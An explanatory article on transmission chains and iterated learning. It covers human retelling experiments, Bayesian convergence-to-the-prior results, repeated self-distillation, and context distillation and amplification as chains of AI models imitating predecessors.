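# Iterated learning and transmission chains: what they show about drift when each AI model is trained to imitate the last

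## What is a transmission chain, and what has it to do with training AI models on other models' outputs?

In a transmission chain, each learner receives material from the one before and produces material for the next, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have run such chains in the laboratory since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett used them to study memory, and linguists later adopted the method to study how languages evolve. Material rarely reaches the end of a chain unchanged. The changes often run in a consistent direction, which depends in large part on what the learners expect or find easy. AI developers also create a chain when they train one language model (a program that learns to produce text by predicting it) on the output of another.

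### A story and its retellings

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, used 116 short stories, each retold by three people in turn. Each person had at least 40 seconds to read the previous version, then wrote it out from memory on the next page.

One story is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away in another town, where she insists she is needed to care for their grandchild. He goes over to any neighbour who is outdoors to talk politics, and the neighbours pretend to have work to do. The first reteller leaves out the neighbours and keeps only a stray remark about the man's political views. The second turns that remark into a marital conflict, in which the couple argue so much about politics that the wife prefers to be with the grandson, who is now ill. The third keeps both the quarrel and the sick grandson,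 but by then the story is about a wife nursing two invalids. Nobody after the first reteller had read a version with the neighbours in it, so later retellers could have brought them back only by inventing them.

Each position in a chain is called a generation. In this chain, the generations were people. Breithaupt and colleagues also had ChatGPT retell the same stories, using different accounts for the retellings, so each generation was a prompted model. In the chains most relevant to what follows, each generation is a newly trained model.

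The process in such a chain is called iterated learning. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, defines it as acquiring knowledge or behaviour by observing others who acquired it in the same way, as when a child learns a language from parents who learned it from their own parents. The definition also covers whole communities, where a learner hears many people at once, but most experiments use a single line of learners because it is easier to see what changed and where.

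Each learner sees only a limited sample of what its predecessor could have produced, and this sample is called the bottleneck. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the example of the phrase "cyan pentagon", which most readers have never met but all understand, because they know the two words and how English combines them. A language with regular parts can pass through a narrow bottleneck because learners can rebuild the phrases they never heard. If a language instead had an unrelated label for each meaning, it would need a very wide bottleneck, because every learner would have to hear every label.

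What they rebuild depends on the prior, or inductive bias: whatever a learner favours before seeing the evidence. Kirby states it with Bayes' rule,

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where *h* is a hypothesis about the system the predecessor was using (a grammar, say) and *d* is the data the learner has seen. *P(d | h)* is the probability of those data if the hypothesis were true, and *P(h)* is the prior. With plenty of data the first factor usually dominates. With little data the prior decides a good deal, so a narrow bottleneck gives a learner's expectations more room to act. The second reteller above had one muddled paragraph to work from, and supplied the rest from a general idea of how marriages go wrong.

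### Copying error and biased change

Material passed down a chain can change for two different reasons, and a single chain seldom shows which one caused the change.

Chance is the simpler of the two. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) describes a chain of learners who each flip a coin a number of times, estimate its bias from the results, and pass on a new coin with that bias. If the first coin is fair, the first learner's estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 flips, or about 16 after only 10. (The standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), for a coin with bias *p* and *n* flips.) These errors favour neither heads nor tails, so the average over many such chains stays the same. But each chain drifts until some learner gets all heads or all tails, and every later coin can then produce only that outcome. Chance therefore tends to remove variety from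 a chain.

Biased change, by contrast, can lead learners from different inputs to the same output. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, imagine a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student who knows the word writes it correctly without thinking, whereas mere copying would pass the mistake on to anyone who borrowed the student's notes. Similarly, children hear "red" applied to many different shades, but they settle on much the same typical red because human colour vision makes that shade stand out. In both cases, the learners reconstruct what they received, and they do so in similar ways.

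An attractor is a form toward which chains move from many different starting points. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes Dan Sperber's warning that an attractor is a statistical pattern which "does not physically 'attract' anything"; chains move toward it because of whatever makes learners change things as they do. Buskell also found four uses of the term in the literature, including a tendency in how individuals transform what they receive and a resting point for a whole population. For chains of models, the useful sense is the form around which the chains cluster.

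Starting many chains from different material can show whether they change only by chance or because their learners share a bias. The chains become more alike if the learners share a bias, and scatter if they change only by chance.

Writers use "drift" in two ways. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) follow population genetics in using it only for unbiased sampling error, which is change due to chance alone. In discussions of AI, it more often means any cumulative change along a chain, whatever the cause. The broad sense is more practical for models, because an observer usually sees the change first and then has to work out whether bias or chance produced it.

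### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and costs less to run. In context distillation, the student and teacher may start as the same model but differ in the input they receive.

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had a prompt, a piece of text placed before every query, that made a language model behave as a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations, according to the review of earlier work in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). The researchers wanted the same behaviour without the prompt, because it took up part of the limited text the model could read at once and required extra computation for every query.

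Training the model on the fourteen conversations looks like the obvious way to get it, and teaches something else. Such training makes the model more likely to produce text resembling the prompt, whereas the prompt's job was to change how the model continued *other* text. So Askell and colleagues took the prompted model's behaviour as the target. Over a large body of ordinary text, they trained a model without the prompt to give the same probabilities as the original model gave with it. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) has the objective in compact form:

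$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid t, x)\,\|\,p_{\text{CD}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *t* is the prompt, *x* an input and *y* a reply. The teacher's probabilities, *p*<sub>LM</sub>, depend on both *t* and *x*, while the student's, *p*<sub>CD</sub>, depend only on *x*. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Training minimizes its average over the inputs in the training set. The formula doesn't constrain the student on inputs unlike those, so its replies there depend on its inductive bias.

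The extra help can also be a scratch-pad instead of a set of instructions. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell and colleagues let the teacher reason step by step on a scratch-pad before answering, then trained the same model to give the final answer directly, without the reasoning. Repeating context distillation creates a transmission chain. Askell and colleagues had already noted that the technique could be applied repeatedly, which they likened to giving a model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

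### The amplify-and-distil loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is the best-known proposal for such repetition. It addresses tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither demonstrate nor reliably recognise the right behaviour. When Christiano and Amodei announced the method for OpenAI, they presented it as a way for humans to supervise such work indirectly.

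Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. One copy of a model, asked directly, could give little better than a snap judgement. So a person asks one copy to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the designs would be, and a third to look for risks, then weighs their answers and reaches a verdict. This is called amplification, which means making a model more capable at a task by giving it extra time, copies, tools or instructions, without retraining it. In the next step, distillation, a successor learns from many pairs of question and verdict, without the intermediate work, until it can give in one step the kind of verdict that previously took a person and several copies. Copies of the successor then become the helpers, and the cycle repeats on harder questions.

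Christiano and colleagues write *H* for the human expert, *X* for the model, and Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the two working together. Their version runs four processes at the same time:

1. *H* receives a question *Q* and poses a subquestion, which *X* answers. After a fixed number of subquestions *H* composes a final answer *A*. The system records every step.
2. A second model, *H′*, learns from these records to predict what *H* would do: which subquestions to ask, and how to combine the replies.
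3. *H′* stands in for *H* and, with the help of *X*, answers many more questions. The system keeps only the pairs (*Q*, *A*).
4. *X* learns to predict *A* from *Q*.

At first *X* answers at random and is no help to *H*, so it learns only what *H* can answer alone. Once *X* can give those simple answers, *H* can use them to work out slightly harder ones, which *X* then learns. The amplified system stays a little ahead of *X*, which "chases this moving target".

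*H′* imitates the person, and *X* imitates the system that contains *H′*, so a person's sense of how much risk is worth a given saving has to pass through both imitations. There is no outside score to show what is lost. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by imitating its own longer searches, but in Go the rules determine who has won. In the loop, a good answer is defined only by how *H* puts the pieces together.

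Their experiments were deliberately small. In one of five tasks, the model had to apply a given reshuffling of up to 64 items as many as 63 times and report where an item ended up. A model that can handle four applications can handle eight by calling itself twice, and a successor can then learn to do eight directly. On all five tasks, the loop learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. *X* was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. A hand-written algorithm stood in for *H*, and every question had a right answer. The results are good evidence that the loop can run stably under those conditions, but they don't show whether it would preserve a person's judgement about transit systems.

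### Where the two subjects meet

A lineage is a chain of models in which each produces training data for the next. Developers can build one in two ways. With a fresh restart, every generation starts from the same base model and inherits only data. With carried-over weights, each generation starts from the previous trained model, so it also inherits that model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Story chains resemble the fresh restart, since each reteller is new to the text. Christiano and colleagues' *X* is a single network trained continuously, so it is a case of carried-over weights.

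The main parts of the two kinds of chain line up as follows.

| Chain of people | Lineage of models |
|---|---|
| Learner | Student model |
| Retelling | Teacher's outputs, which serve as training data |
| Bottleneck: the one version a learner reads | Finite training set |
| Prior | Student's inductive bias, from its design, starting weights and training method |

Amplification has no counterpart in the left-hand column, because a reteller has no team of assistants to help between reading the story and writing it down. Whether the parallel still holds is debatable.

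People usually value the first system in a lineage for a trait, meaning a measurable tendency such as a preference, a tone or a readiness to refuse harmful requests. A student that keeps 98 per cent of the trait would pass for a faithful copy in most tests. If every step lost that much in the same direction and nothing restored it, 82 per cent would remain after ten steps and 36 per cent after fifty. The losses might instead cancel out, or students might pick up the trait readily and exaggerate it. Smith calls the likely consequences of training new language models on the output of current ones a "pressing question", and it has become more pressing as model outputs have become a routine part of later models' training. The amplify-and-distil loop depends on imitation at every turn, so it matters whether repeated imitation preserves what people wanted in the first system.

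## Why does a chain of learners drift, and where does it end up?

A chain can drift even if every learner in it reasons perfectly, because each learner's prior influences the data the next one learns from. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed that, for one kind of learner, the chain eventually reflects only the prior, whatever the first learner believed and however much evidence passes between generations.

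### Convergence to the prior

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, this time with its denominator written out:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d)=\sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The posterior, *P(h | d)*, is the probability a learner should give to hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*. *P(d)* is the probability of those data averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

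Bayes' rule gives a learner a probability for each language, but the learner has to speak one of them, so it also needs a way to choose. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample, meaning they choose each language with a probability equal to its posterior probability. A learner who thinks language A is 70 per cent likely adopts it seven times in ten. People in learning experiments often match their choices to probabilities in much the same way.

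Now take a teacher who holds hypothesis *j*. The teacher might produce many different data sets, and each would lead the learner to hypothesis *i* with some probability. Adding up over all of them gives the chance that a teacher with *j* produces a learner with *i*:

$$P(h_{n+1}=i \mid h_n=j)=\sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j)$$

The next hypothesis depends only on the present one, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Under conditions described below, a Markov chain settles into a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that one more generation leaves unchanged. The University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015) presents this distribution as a tally of how often each type of language appears in a long chain. The proportions eventually stop changing, even though the language itself still changes from time to time.

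To see that the prior is such a distribution, suppose that the teacher's hypothesis already follows it, so that the teacher holds *j* with probability *P(j)*. The chance that the learner ends up with *i* is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{j}\sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j)\,P(j) &= \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\sum_{j} P(d \mid j)\,P(j) \\
&= \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d) \\
&= \sum_{d} P(d \mid i)\,P(i) \\
&= P(i)
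\end{aligned}$$

The first line only changes the order of addition. The inner sum is *P(d)* by definition, which gives the second line. Bayes' rule then turns *P(i | d)P(d)* into *P(d | i)P(i)*. In the last step, the probabilities of all the data sets that *i* could produce add up to 1. The learner therefore holds *i* with probability *P(i)*, as the teacher did.

Griffiths and Kalish also give an informal reason why chains that start elsewhere move toward the prior. What the first learner saw is a single piece of information that leaves a weaker trace in each later generation, while the prior affects every learner afresh. They also noticed that alternately choosing a hypothesis from data and data from a hypothesis is the same procedure as Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions. Known results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to chains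 of learners, including the result that the distance from the end point shrinks geometrically.

### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner sees one observation, either *a*, which fits A, or *b*, which fits B. The observation matches the teacher's hypothesis 90 per cent of the time.

A learner who sees *a* gives A a posterior of

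$$P(A \mid a)=\frac{0.9\times0.8}{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2}=0.973$$

and one who sees *b* gives it

$$P(A \mid b)=\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}=0.308$$

A teacher who holds A produces *a* nine times in ten, so the learner chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. If the teacher holds B, the learner chooses A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. B is therefore harder to pass on, since more than a third of learners whose teacher holds B choose A, while fewer than a tenth of those whose teacher holds A choose B.

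If the first learner holds B, the chance of finding B is 0.63 one generation later, 0.43 after two and 0.23 after five, and it settles at 0.20, which is B's prior. The general formula is

$$P(\text{B after } n \text{ generations})=0.2+0.8\times0.532^{\,n}$$

The 0.532 is the difference between 0.906 and 0.374. It measures how much the teacher's hypothesis affects the learner's, and it equals the fraction of the distance to the prior that remains after each generation. In the general theory, this number is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. The chain would reach the prior in one step if the number were 0, because the teacher's hypothesis would make no difference, and it would never move if the number were 1, because learners would always adopt the teacher's hypothesis.

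The speed of convergence thus depends on how informative the data are. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, found that more examples and fewer errors both slow a chain down without changing where it goes. The same happens in the two-hypothesis chain when learners see more, or more reliable, evidence:

| What each learner sees | Share of the distance to the prior left after each generation | Generations needed to halve the distance | Chance of B after five generations | Chance of B in the long run |
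|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation, 90% reliable | 0.53 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Three observations, 90% reliable | 0.87 | 4.9 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| One observation, 99% reliable | 0.94 | 11 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

For sampling learners, then, a wide bottleneck slows drift, sometimes considerably, but doesn't change where the chain ends up. In their 2005 simulations, Griffiths and Kalish gave learners a choice of 260 small languages, four of them compositional (built from reusable parts) and 256 with an arbitrary word for each meaning. Learners assigned half of the prior probability to the four compositional languages. When each learner saw ten examples, some compositional languages lasted for hundreds of generations. Yet over 10,000 generations, every language turned up about as often as its prior implied, just as it did when learners saw a single example. Anyone who watched the slower chain for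 only fifty generations could easily have concluded that it was stable.

In the two-hypothesis chain, learners go on switching between A and B for ever, so convergence to the prior doesn't mean that every chain ends at the favourite hypothesis. A run of A lasts about 10.7 generations on average and a run of B about 2.7, so B holds a fifth of the positions in the long run. The steady 2 per cent loss imagined earlier would eventually remove a trait, but here the loss slows as the chain nears the prior, and on average it stops there. A trait that is more likely under the learners' prior than in the first system would become more common.

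Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly, as a summary of everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard for a learner to adopt, including limits on memory and what the learner has picked up from other subjects. They suggest reading it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before choosing a given hypothesis.

### What the proof assumes

The result is a theorem, so its weak points lie in its assumptions, and there are several:

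- Learners use Bayes' rule and sample from the posterior. The result for data also holds if each learner averages its predictions over all the hypotheses.
- Every learner has the same prior and the same way of learning. When a chain mixes learners with different biases, Navarro and colleagues found that the stronger biases prevail, according to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021).
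- Learners know how a hypothesis gives rise to data, including how often errors occur.
- The data come from one predecessor and from nowhere else. When Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, let samplers learn from several teachers at once, the end point no longer matched the prior.
- Learners can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of generations, and the chain doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. If A and B always produced different observations and no errors occurred, every learner would copy its teacher exactly and the chain would stay wherever it began.

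The third assumption is easy to overlook, but relaxing it in the two-hypothesis chain changes the result substantially. Suppose the observations are still 90 per cent reliable, but every learner believes they are 99 per cent reliable. Learners then give too much weight to stray observations, and the chance of A settles at 0.58 instead of 0.80. Because they still sample and have the same prior, an observer who inferred that prior from the end of the chain would be badly wrong.

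### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Convergence to the prior was hard to reconcile with earlier results. In the computer simulations that Kirby reviews, structured languages emerged from random beginnings with many kinds of learner, from neural networks to programs that wrote explicit grammars. Up to a limit, they emerged faster when each learner saw less of the language. The width of the bottleneck seemed to matter most, and it affected how regular the resulting languages were. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an early version of a paper they published in 2007, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths asked how the width could matter so much if the bottleneck has no effect on the end point.

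Their answer was that it depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Instead of sampling, a learner can maximise, which means always picking the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Maximising is arguably more rational, since it gives the best chance of picking the hypothesis the teacher held.

The numbers from the example above give a different result for maximisers. With a prior of 0.8 for A, a learner who sees *b* assigns a posterior of 0.31 to A and 0.69 to B, and so picks B. A learner who sees *a* picks A. Every learner therefore follows the observation, which matches the teacher's hypothesis nine times in ten, whether that is A or B. This makes A and B equally easy to pass on, so the chain settles at 50/50 despite the prior favouring A four to one.

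If the prior for A rises to 0.95, a learner who sees *b* still gives A a posterior of 0.68, so every learner picks A whatever it sees. The chain reaches A in one generation and never leaves. The change happens at a prior of exactly 0.9, where a single observation of *b* balances the prior for A. The chain splits evenly between A and B just below that point but loses B just above it. With samplers, moving the prior from 0.89 to 0.91 would move the end point by only two percentage points.

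The weaker bias has no effect in this example, but often it has a large one. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language model, unlike the example so far, some observations fit both hypotheses equally well. Suppose that half of them do, that the other half are 90 per cent reliable as before, and that the prior for A is only 0.51. After an uninformative observation, a sampler chooses A 51 per cent of the time, while a maximiser always chooses it, because even the slightest preference decides a tie. In a chain of maximisers, a teacher who holds B therefore has a 55 per cent chance of producing a learner who holds A (50 per cent from uninformative observations and 5 per cent from errors). A teacher who holds A produces a learner who holds B only through an error, which has a 5 per cent chance. In the long run, A's share is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.05), or 92 per cent.

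A preference of 51 to 49 therefore becomes one of 92 to 8. A prior of 0.85 would also give 92 per cent, because between 0.5 and 0.9 it matters only which hypothesis has the higher prior. The bottleneck also matters, because it affects how often the evidence leaves a tie. If each learner with the prior of 0.51 sees three such observations instead of one, A's share falls to 84 per cent, and with ten it falls to 79. For samplers, A's share would be 51 per cent regardless of the number of observations.

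Dowman and colleagues showed the same effect in a model closer to real grammar. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a verb belongs to a class that determines its past tense. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular because they put all four meanings in the same class. The learners had only a mild preference for regularity. They gave each completely regular language 1.7 times the prior probability of each completely irregular one, and the four completely regular languages together had 2.3 per cent of the prior probability.

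Chains of sampling learners would have spent 2.3 per cent of their generations on those four languages. For maximisers the figure was 58 per cent when each learner saw ten examples, 70 per cent with six and 84 per cent with three. Dowman and colleagues give the probability of a single language of each type, so these percentages are four times theirs. They found that the strength of the bias often had no effect on the result, but the order in which it ranked the languages had a large effect.

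The bottleneck can also be tighter for some parts of a language than for others. In another simulation, with eight meanings, learners met some meanings much more often than others, and irregular forms survived mainly among the common ones. The ten most frequent English verbs likewise all have irregular past tenses. Learners hear "went" so often that they don't need a rule to produce it. By the same reasoning, we would expect rare behaviour in any lineage to move toward the learners' bias before common behaviour does.

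A tighter bottleneck does not always strengthen the bias, though, because more data can make the prior more influential. Ferdinand and Zuidema ran chains of maximisers with three hypotheses and priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With one observation per learner, the chain spent a third of its time on each hypothesis. With two observations, the shares were 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. A single observation always outweighed the prior, but two observations could support different hypotheses, and the learners then relied on the prior.

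No theorem for maximisers is as general as the one for samplers. Griffiths and Kalish show that a maximising chain corresponds to a randomised form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, so they expect the chain to centre roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior, with a spread that depends on how often learners change hypotheses. The 50/50 chain shows how rough this approximation can be. The exact end point depends on the hypotheses, the error rate and the amount of data, so it has to be calculated for each case.

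If the learners in a chain sample and the other assumptions hold, the long-run proportions directly measure their biases. If they maximise, a strong tendency at the end of the chain may come from a bias too slight to detect by testing any single learner. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of learner a language model resembles.

### Repeated self-distillation

A related result applies directly to distillation and doesn't rely on Bayes' rule. In self-distillation, a developer trains a teacher model on labelled examples, replaces the labels with the teacher's predictions, and trains a student of the same design from scratch on those. Researchers had noticed that the student often did better than its teacher on new examples, which was puzzling because it had received no new information. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett,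 2020) explains why the student improves and why the improvement can't continue indefinitely over repeated rounds.

The study examined kernel regression, a method of fitting a curve to data points. The learner picks the curve with the smallest penalty among those whose average squared error is at most ε. If the penalty measures roughness, for instance, the learner picks the smoothest of these curves. This preference for low-penalty curves is the learner's inductive bias.

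A fitted curve of this kind is a weighted sum of basis functions, some of them smooth and some jagged. Each has a number *d<sub>k</sub>*, which is large if the penalty allows that function cheaply and small if it doesn't. One round of training multiplies the part of the labels that lies along function *k* by

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c}$$

where *c* is a positive number that reflects how strongly the penalty acts in that round. The factor is always below 1, and it is smallest for the functions that the penalty discourages most. The next round then applies another such factor to what remains.

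If a smooth function has *d* = 9, a jagged one has *d* = 1, and *c* stays at 1 for simplicity, the first fit keeps 90 per cent of the smooth part and 50 per cent of the jagged part. After five rounds, 59 per cent of the smooth part and 3 per cent of the jagged part remain. The ratio between these fractions has grown from 1.8 to about 19. Mobahi and colleagues prove that such ratios keep growing with each round, at least while they can guarantee that the curve hasn't collapsed, so the student effectively uses fewer and fewer basis functions.

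This explains why the early rounds help. Random errors in the original labels produce a lot of jagged detail, and one or two rounds remove it while leaving the broad shape mostly intact. Further rounds flatten the broad shape too. Mobahi and colleagues demonstrated both stages with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fitted curve first moved closer to the true wave, then became too flat, and after four fits it collapsed to zero everywhere.

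The collapse comes suddenly because *c* doesn't in fact stay constant. The permitted error is the same in every round while the labels shrink, so the penalty has more and more room to act. Eventually a flat line at zero is within the permitted error of the labels. As it has the lowest penalty of all, the learner picks it, and every later student learns to predict zero. Mobahi and colleagues give a number of rounds that is guaranteed to come before this happens:

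$$\underline{t}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y_0\rVert}{\sqrt{K\epsilon}}-1\right)$$

Here ‖*y*<sub>0</sub>‖ is the overall size of the original labels, *K* is the number of examples, and *κ* is the largest *d* divided by the smallest. If the labels are ten times the size of the permitted error and *κ* is 3, three rounds are guaranteed. A smaller permitted error guarantees more rounds, but the narrowing can be more severe by the end of them. Every student would reproduce its teacher's labels unchanged only if the error were exactly zero.

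The learner's bias is enough to make a chain drift, even without sampling error or a shortage of data from the teacher. Every student receives the teacher's exact prediction at every training point, but it never quite reproduces those predictions and always departs from them in the same direction.

With a fixed penalty, this kind of regression is also a maximising learner, because it picks the most probable curve under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Repeated self-distillation is then a chain of maximising learners with no randomness between generations. It ends at the most probable curve under the prior, which here is a flat line, much as the two-hypothesis chain locked into A.

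Mobahi and colleagues then tried repeated self-distillation on neural networks. They trained two standard image-recognition networks, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small labelled photographs. They ran more than ten rounds, whereas earlier work had stopped at one or two. Accuracy on new images tended to rise at first and then fall. Accuracy on the training images, measured against the original labels, fell as the rounds went on. The researchers also trained fresh networks on the original labels and stopped each when its error matched that of a distilled network. The two kinds performed differently on new images, so repeated distillation isn't simply equivalent to training less thoroughly.

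These experiments matter because the theorem covers a narrow case. It assumes squared error, the same training inputs in every round, the same penalty and permitted error throughout, and labels that come only from the previous model. It also assumes that the learner finds the best permitted curve exactly. The theoretical link between kernel regression and neural networks holds only for extremely wide networks, and ordinary ones may behave differently. A lineage of language models trained on sampled text meets almost none of these conditions. The theorem gives a reason to expect fine detail to disappear before broad patterns, but no way to estimate how many generations that would take.

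The curve collapses only if students never see the original labels. In *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, Borup and Andersen (2021) trained each student on a mixture of the true labels, with weight *α*, and the previous model's predictions, with weight 1 − *α*. They kept the strength of the penalty, *λ*, fixed. For any *α* above zero, repeated distillation converges to the same curve as a single ordinary fit to the true labels with a penalty of *λ*/*α*. If true labels make up a quarter of the mixture, for example, the final curve is the same as that of a single fit with four times the penalty.

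For the smooth and jagged functions above, with *λ* = 1, the shares that survive are:

| | After one round | After five rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth part, no true labels | 90% | 59% | 0% |
| Smooth part, true labels at a quarter | 90% | 74% | 69% |
| Jagged part, no true labels | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Jagged part, true labels at a quarter | 50% | 21% | 20% |

The true labels contribute the same amount in every round, while the original information in the predictions keeps shrinking. Eventually the two balance. Convergence is quick, usually taking fewer than ten rounds in Borup and Andersen's example with a noisy sine wave. Their proof assumes that *α*, the inputs and the penalty stay the same from round to round.

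They also derived the best weight to use at each step and estimated it for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 over five rounds of distillation. The estimated weights performed about as well as the best fixed weight found by trial. A very small weight on the true labels still prevents total collapse, but it preserves little. If true labels made up 1 per cent of the mixture, the chain in the example would keep 8 per cent of the smooth part and 1 per cent of the jagged part in the long run.

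## What happens when people pass material along a chain?

Psychologists saw people change material in consistent ways long before a theorem predicted it. In the chains that Frederic Bartlett described in 1932, each person studied a text or drawing, then reproduced it from memory for the next person. The texts ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that the texts became much shorter and lost many details, until only the gist remained. Readers also made the stories more coherent. Bartlett's English participants could not understand the supernatural events in the folk tales, so they dropped them or replaced them with something more familiar. The drawings moved toward conventional depictions, according to Kirby, Griffiths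 and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*.

Bartlett concluded that people mostly rebuild what they remember, starting from an overall impression and filling it in from what they already know. The folk tales survived better than his other material, which he attributed to readers knowing how such tales usually go. Results from later chains largely supported his conclusion. But Bartlett had no separate measure of his readers' expectations, so he had to infer them from the same changes he wanted to explain.

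His chains also mixed three kinds of change. Simplification removes material, such as details, words or distinctions. Regularisation removes unpredictable variation, as when learners settle on one of two words that had alternated for the same object. Systematic distortion shifts the content toward something specific that learners expect, and can do so without making the material shorter or more regular.

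### From any starting curve to a rising line

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction that chains converge to the learners' prior. They needed a task for which they already knew people's bias, so they had students learn how one quantity depends on another. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical bar to go with it, and then saw a third bar showing the correct height. After 50 trials, the student did 50 more without correction, half of them with lengths that had not come up in training. Those 50 answers became the correct answers for the next student. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

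Earlier research had found that people expect a rising straight line in such tasks (the longer one bar, the taller the other) and learn it fastest. The experiment had 32 chains of nine students each. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from randomly matched pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 had reached a rising line, usually within a few generations. These included the eight that started with one and 20 of the 24 that didn't.

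Three of the remaining chains ended at a falling line, and one had not settled. Eleven chains produced the falling line for at least one generation, including two that began with random pairs and one that began with the curve. If learners sample, a prior with most of its weight on the rising line and a little on the falling one would produce this pattern.

The change from a falling to a rising line is a clear case of systematic distortion. The two lines are equally simple and regular, so a general preference for simplicity or regularity can't explain why one replaced the other.

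### Fewer words, or words with parts

An artificial language can change in more ways than a line can. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked students to learn "alien" words for 27 pictures, which showed every combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each student trained on the words for 14 pictures, then named all 27, including the 13 whose words they had never seen. The next student trained on a new selection from those answers. Each chain began with 27 random words and ran for ten students, who believed they were reproducing the language as best they could.

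The researchers ran four such chains. They then ran a second experiment with four more chains of ten, in which they removed ambiguity from the training material. If a student had used one word for several pictures, the next student saw it with only one of them, chosen at random. The average number of different words in each experiment was as follows:

| Generation | Plain transmission | Ambiguous words filtered out |
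|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 |

The first generation is the same in both columns because the starting language had no ambiguous words to filter. The first students therefore all did the same task and lost about the same number of words. The filter made a difference only from the second student onward.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) re-analysed the original data. Under plain transmission, the 27 distinct words fell to between two and five within ten generations, an average of 0.14 distinct words per picture. With the filter, the average was 0.59. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.17 to 0.74, so the filter clearly helped, but with four chains in each condition the size of its effect is quite uncertain. Capone made the comparison because something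 similar had happened with two neural networks. One had to describe rules to the other, and when it learned from reward alone, it ended up sending nearly the same message for every rule. Capone doesn't suggest that the mechanism is the same in people.

The plain chains lost words, but the surviving words followed a pattern. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had a separate word for each shape. A student who had seen half the pictures could work out the words for the rest from these rules. Toward the end of some chains, students gave the same word as their predecessor for every picture, including those they had never seen named. Simplification had made the language easy to pass on, but it had also removed many distinctions. All four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant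 concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

In the filtered chains, ambiguous words could not make a language easier to learn, because no student was shown the same word with two meanings. Some chains instead developed words made of meaningful parts. In one, *ne-* meant black and *la-* blue, *-ho-* meant circle and *-ki-* triangle, and *-plo* meant bouncing and *-pilu* spiralling, so *nehoplo* was a bouncing black circle. The parts kept changing as students lost some and reinterpreted others. In one chain, the number of words fell from 25 to 13 in a single generation.

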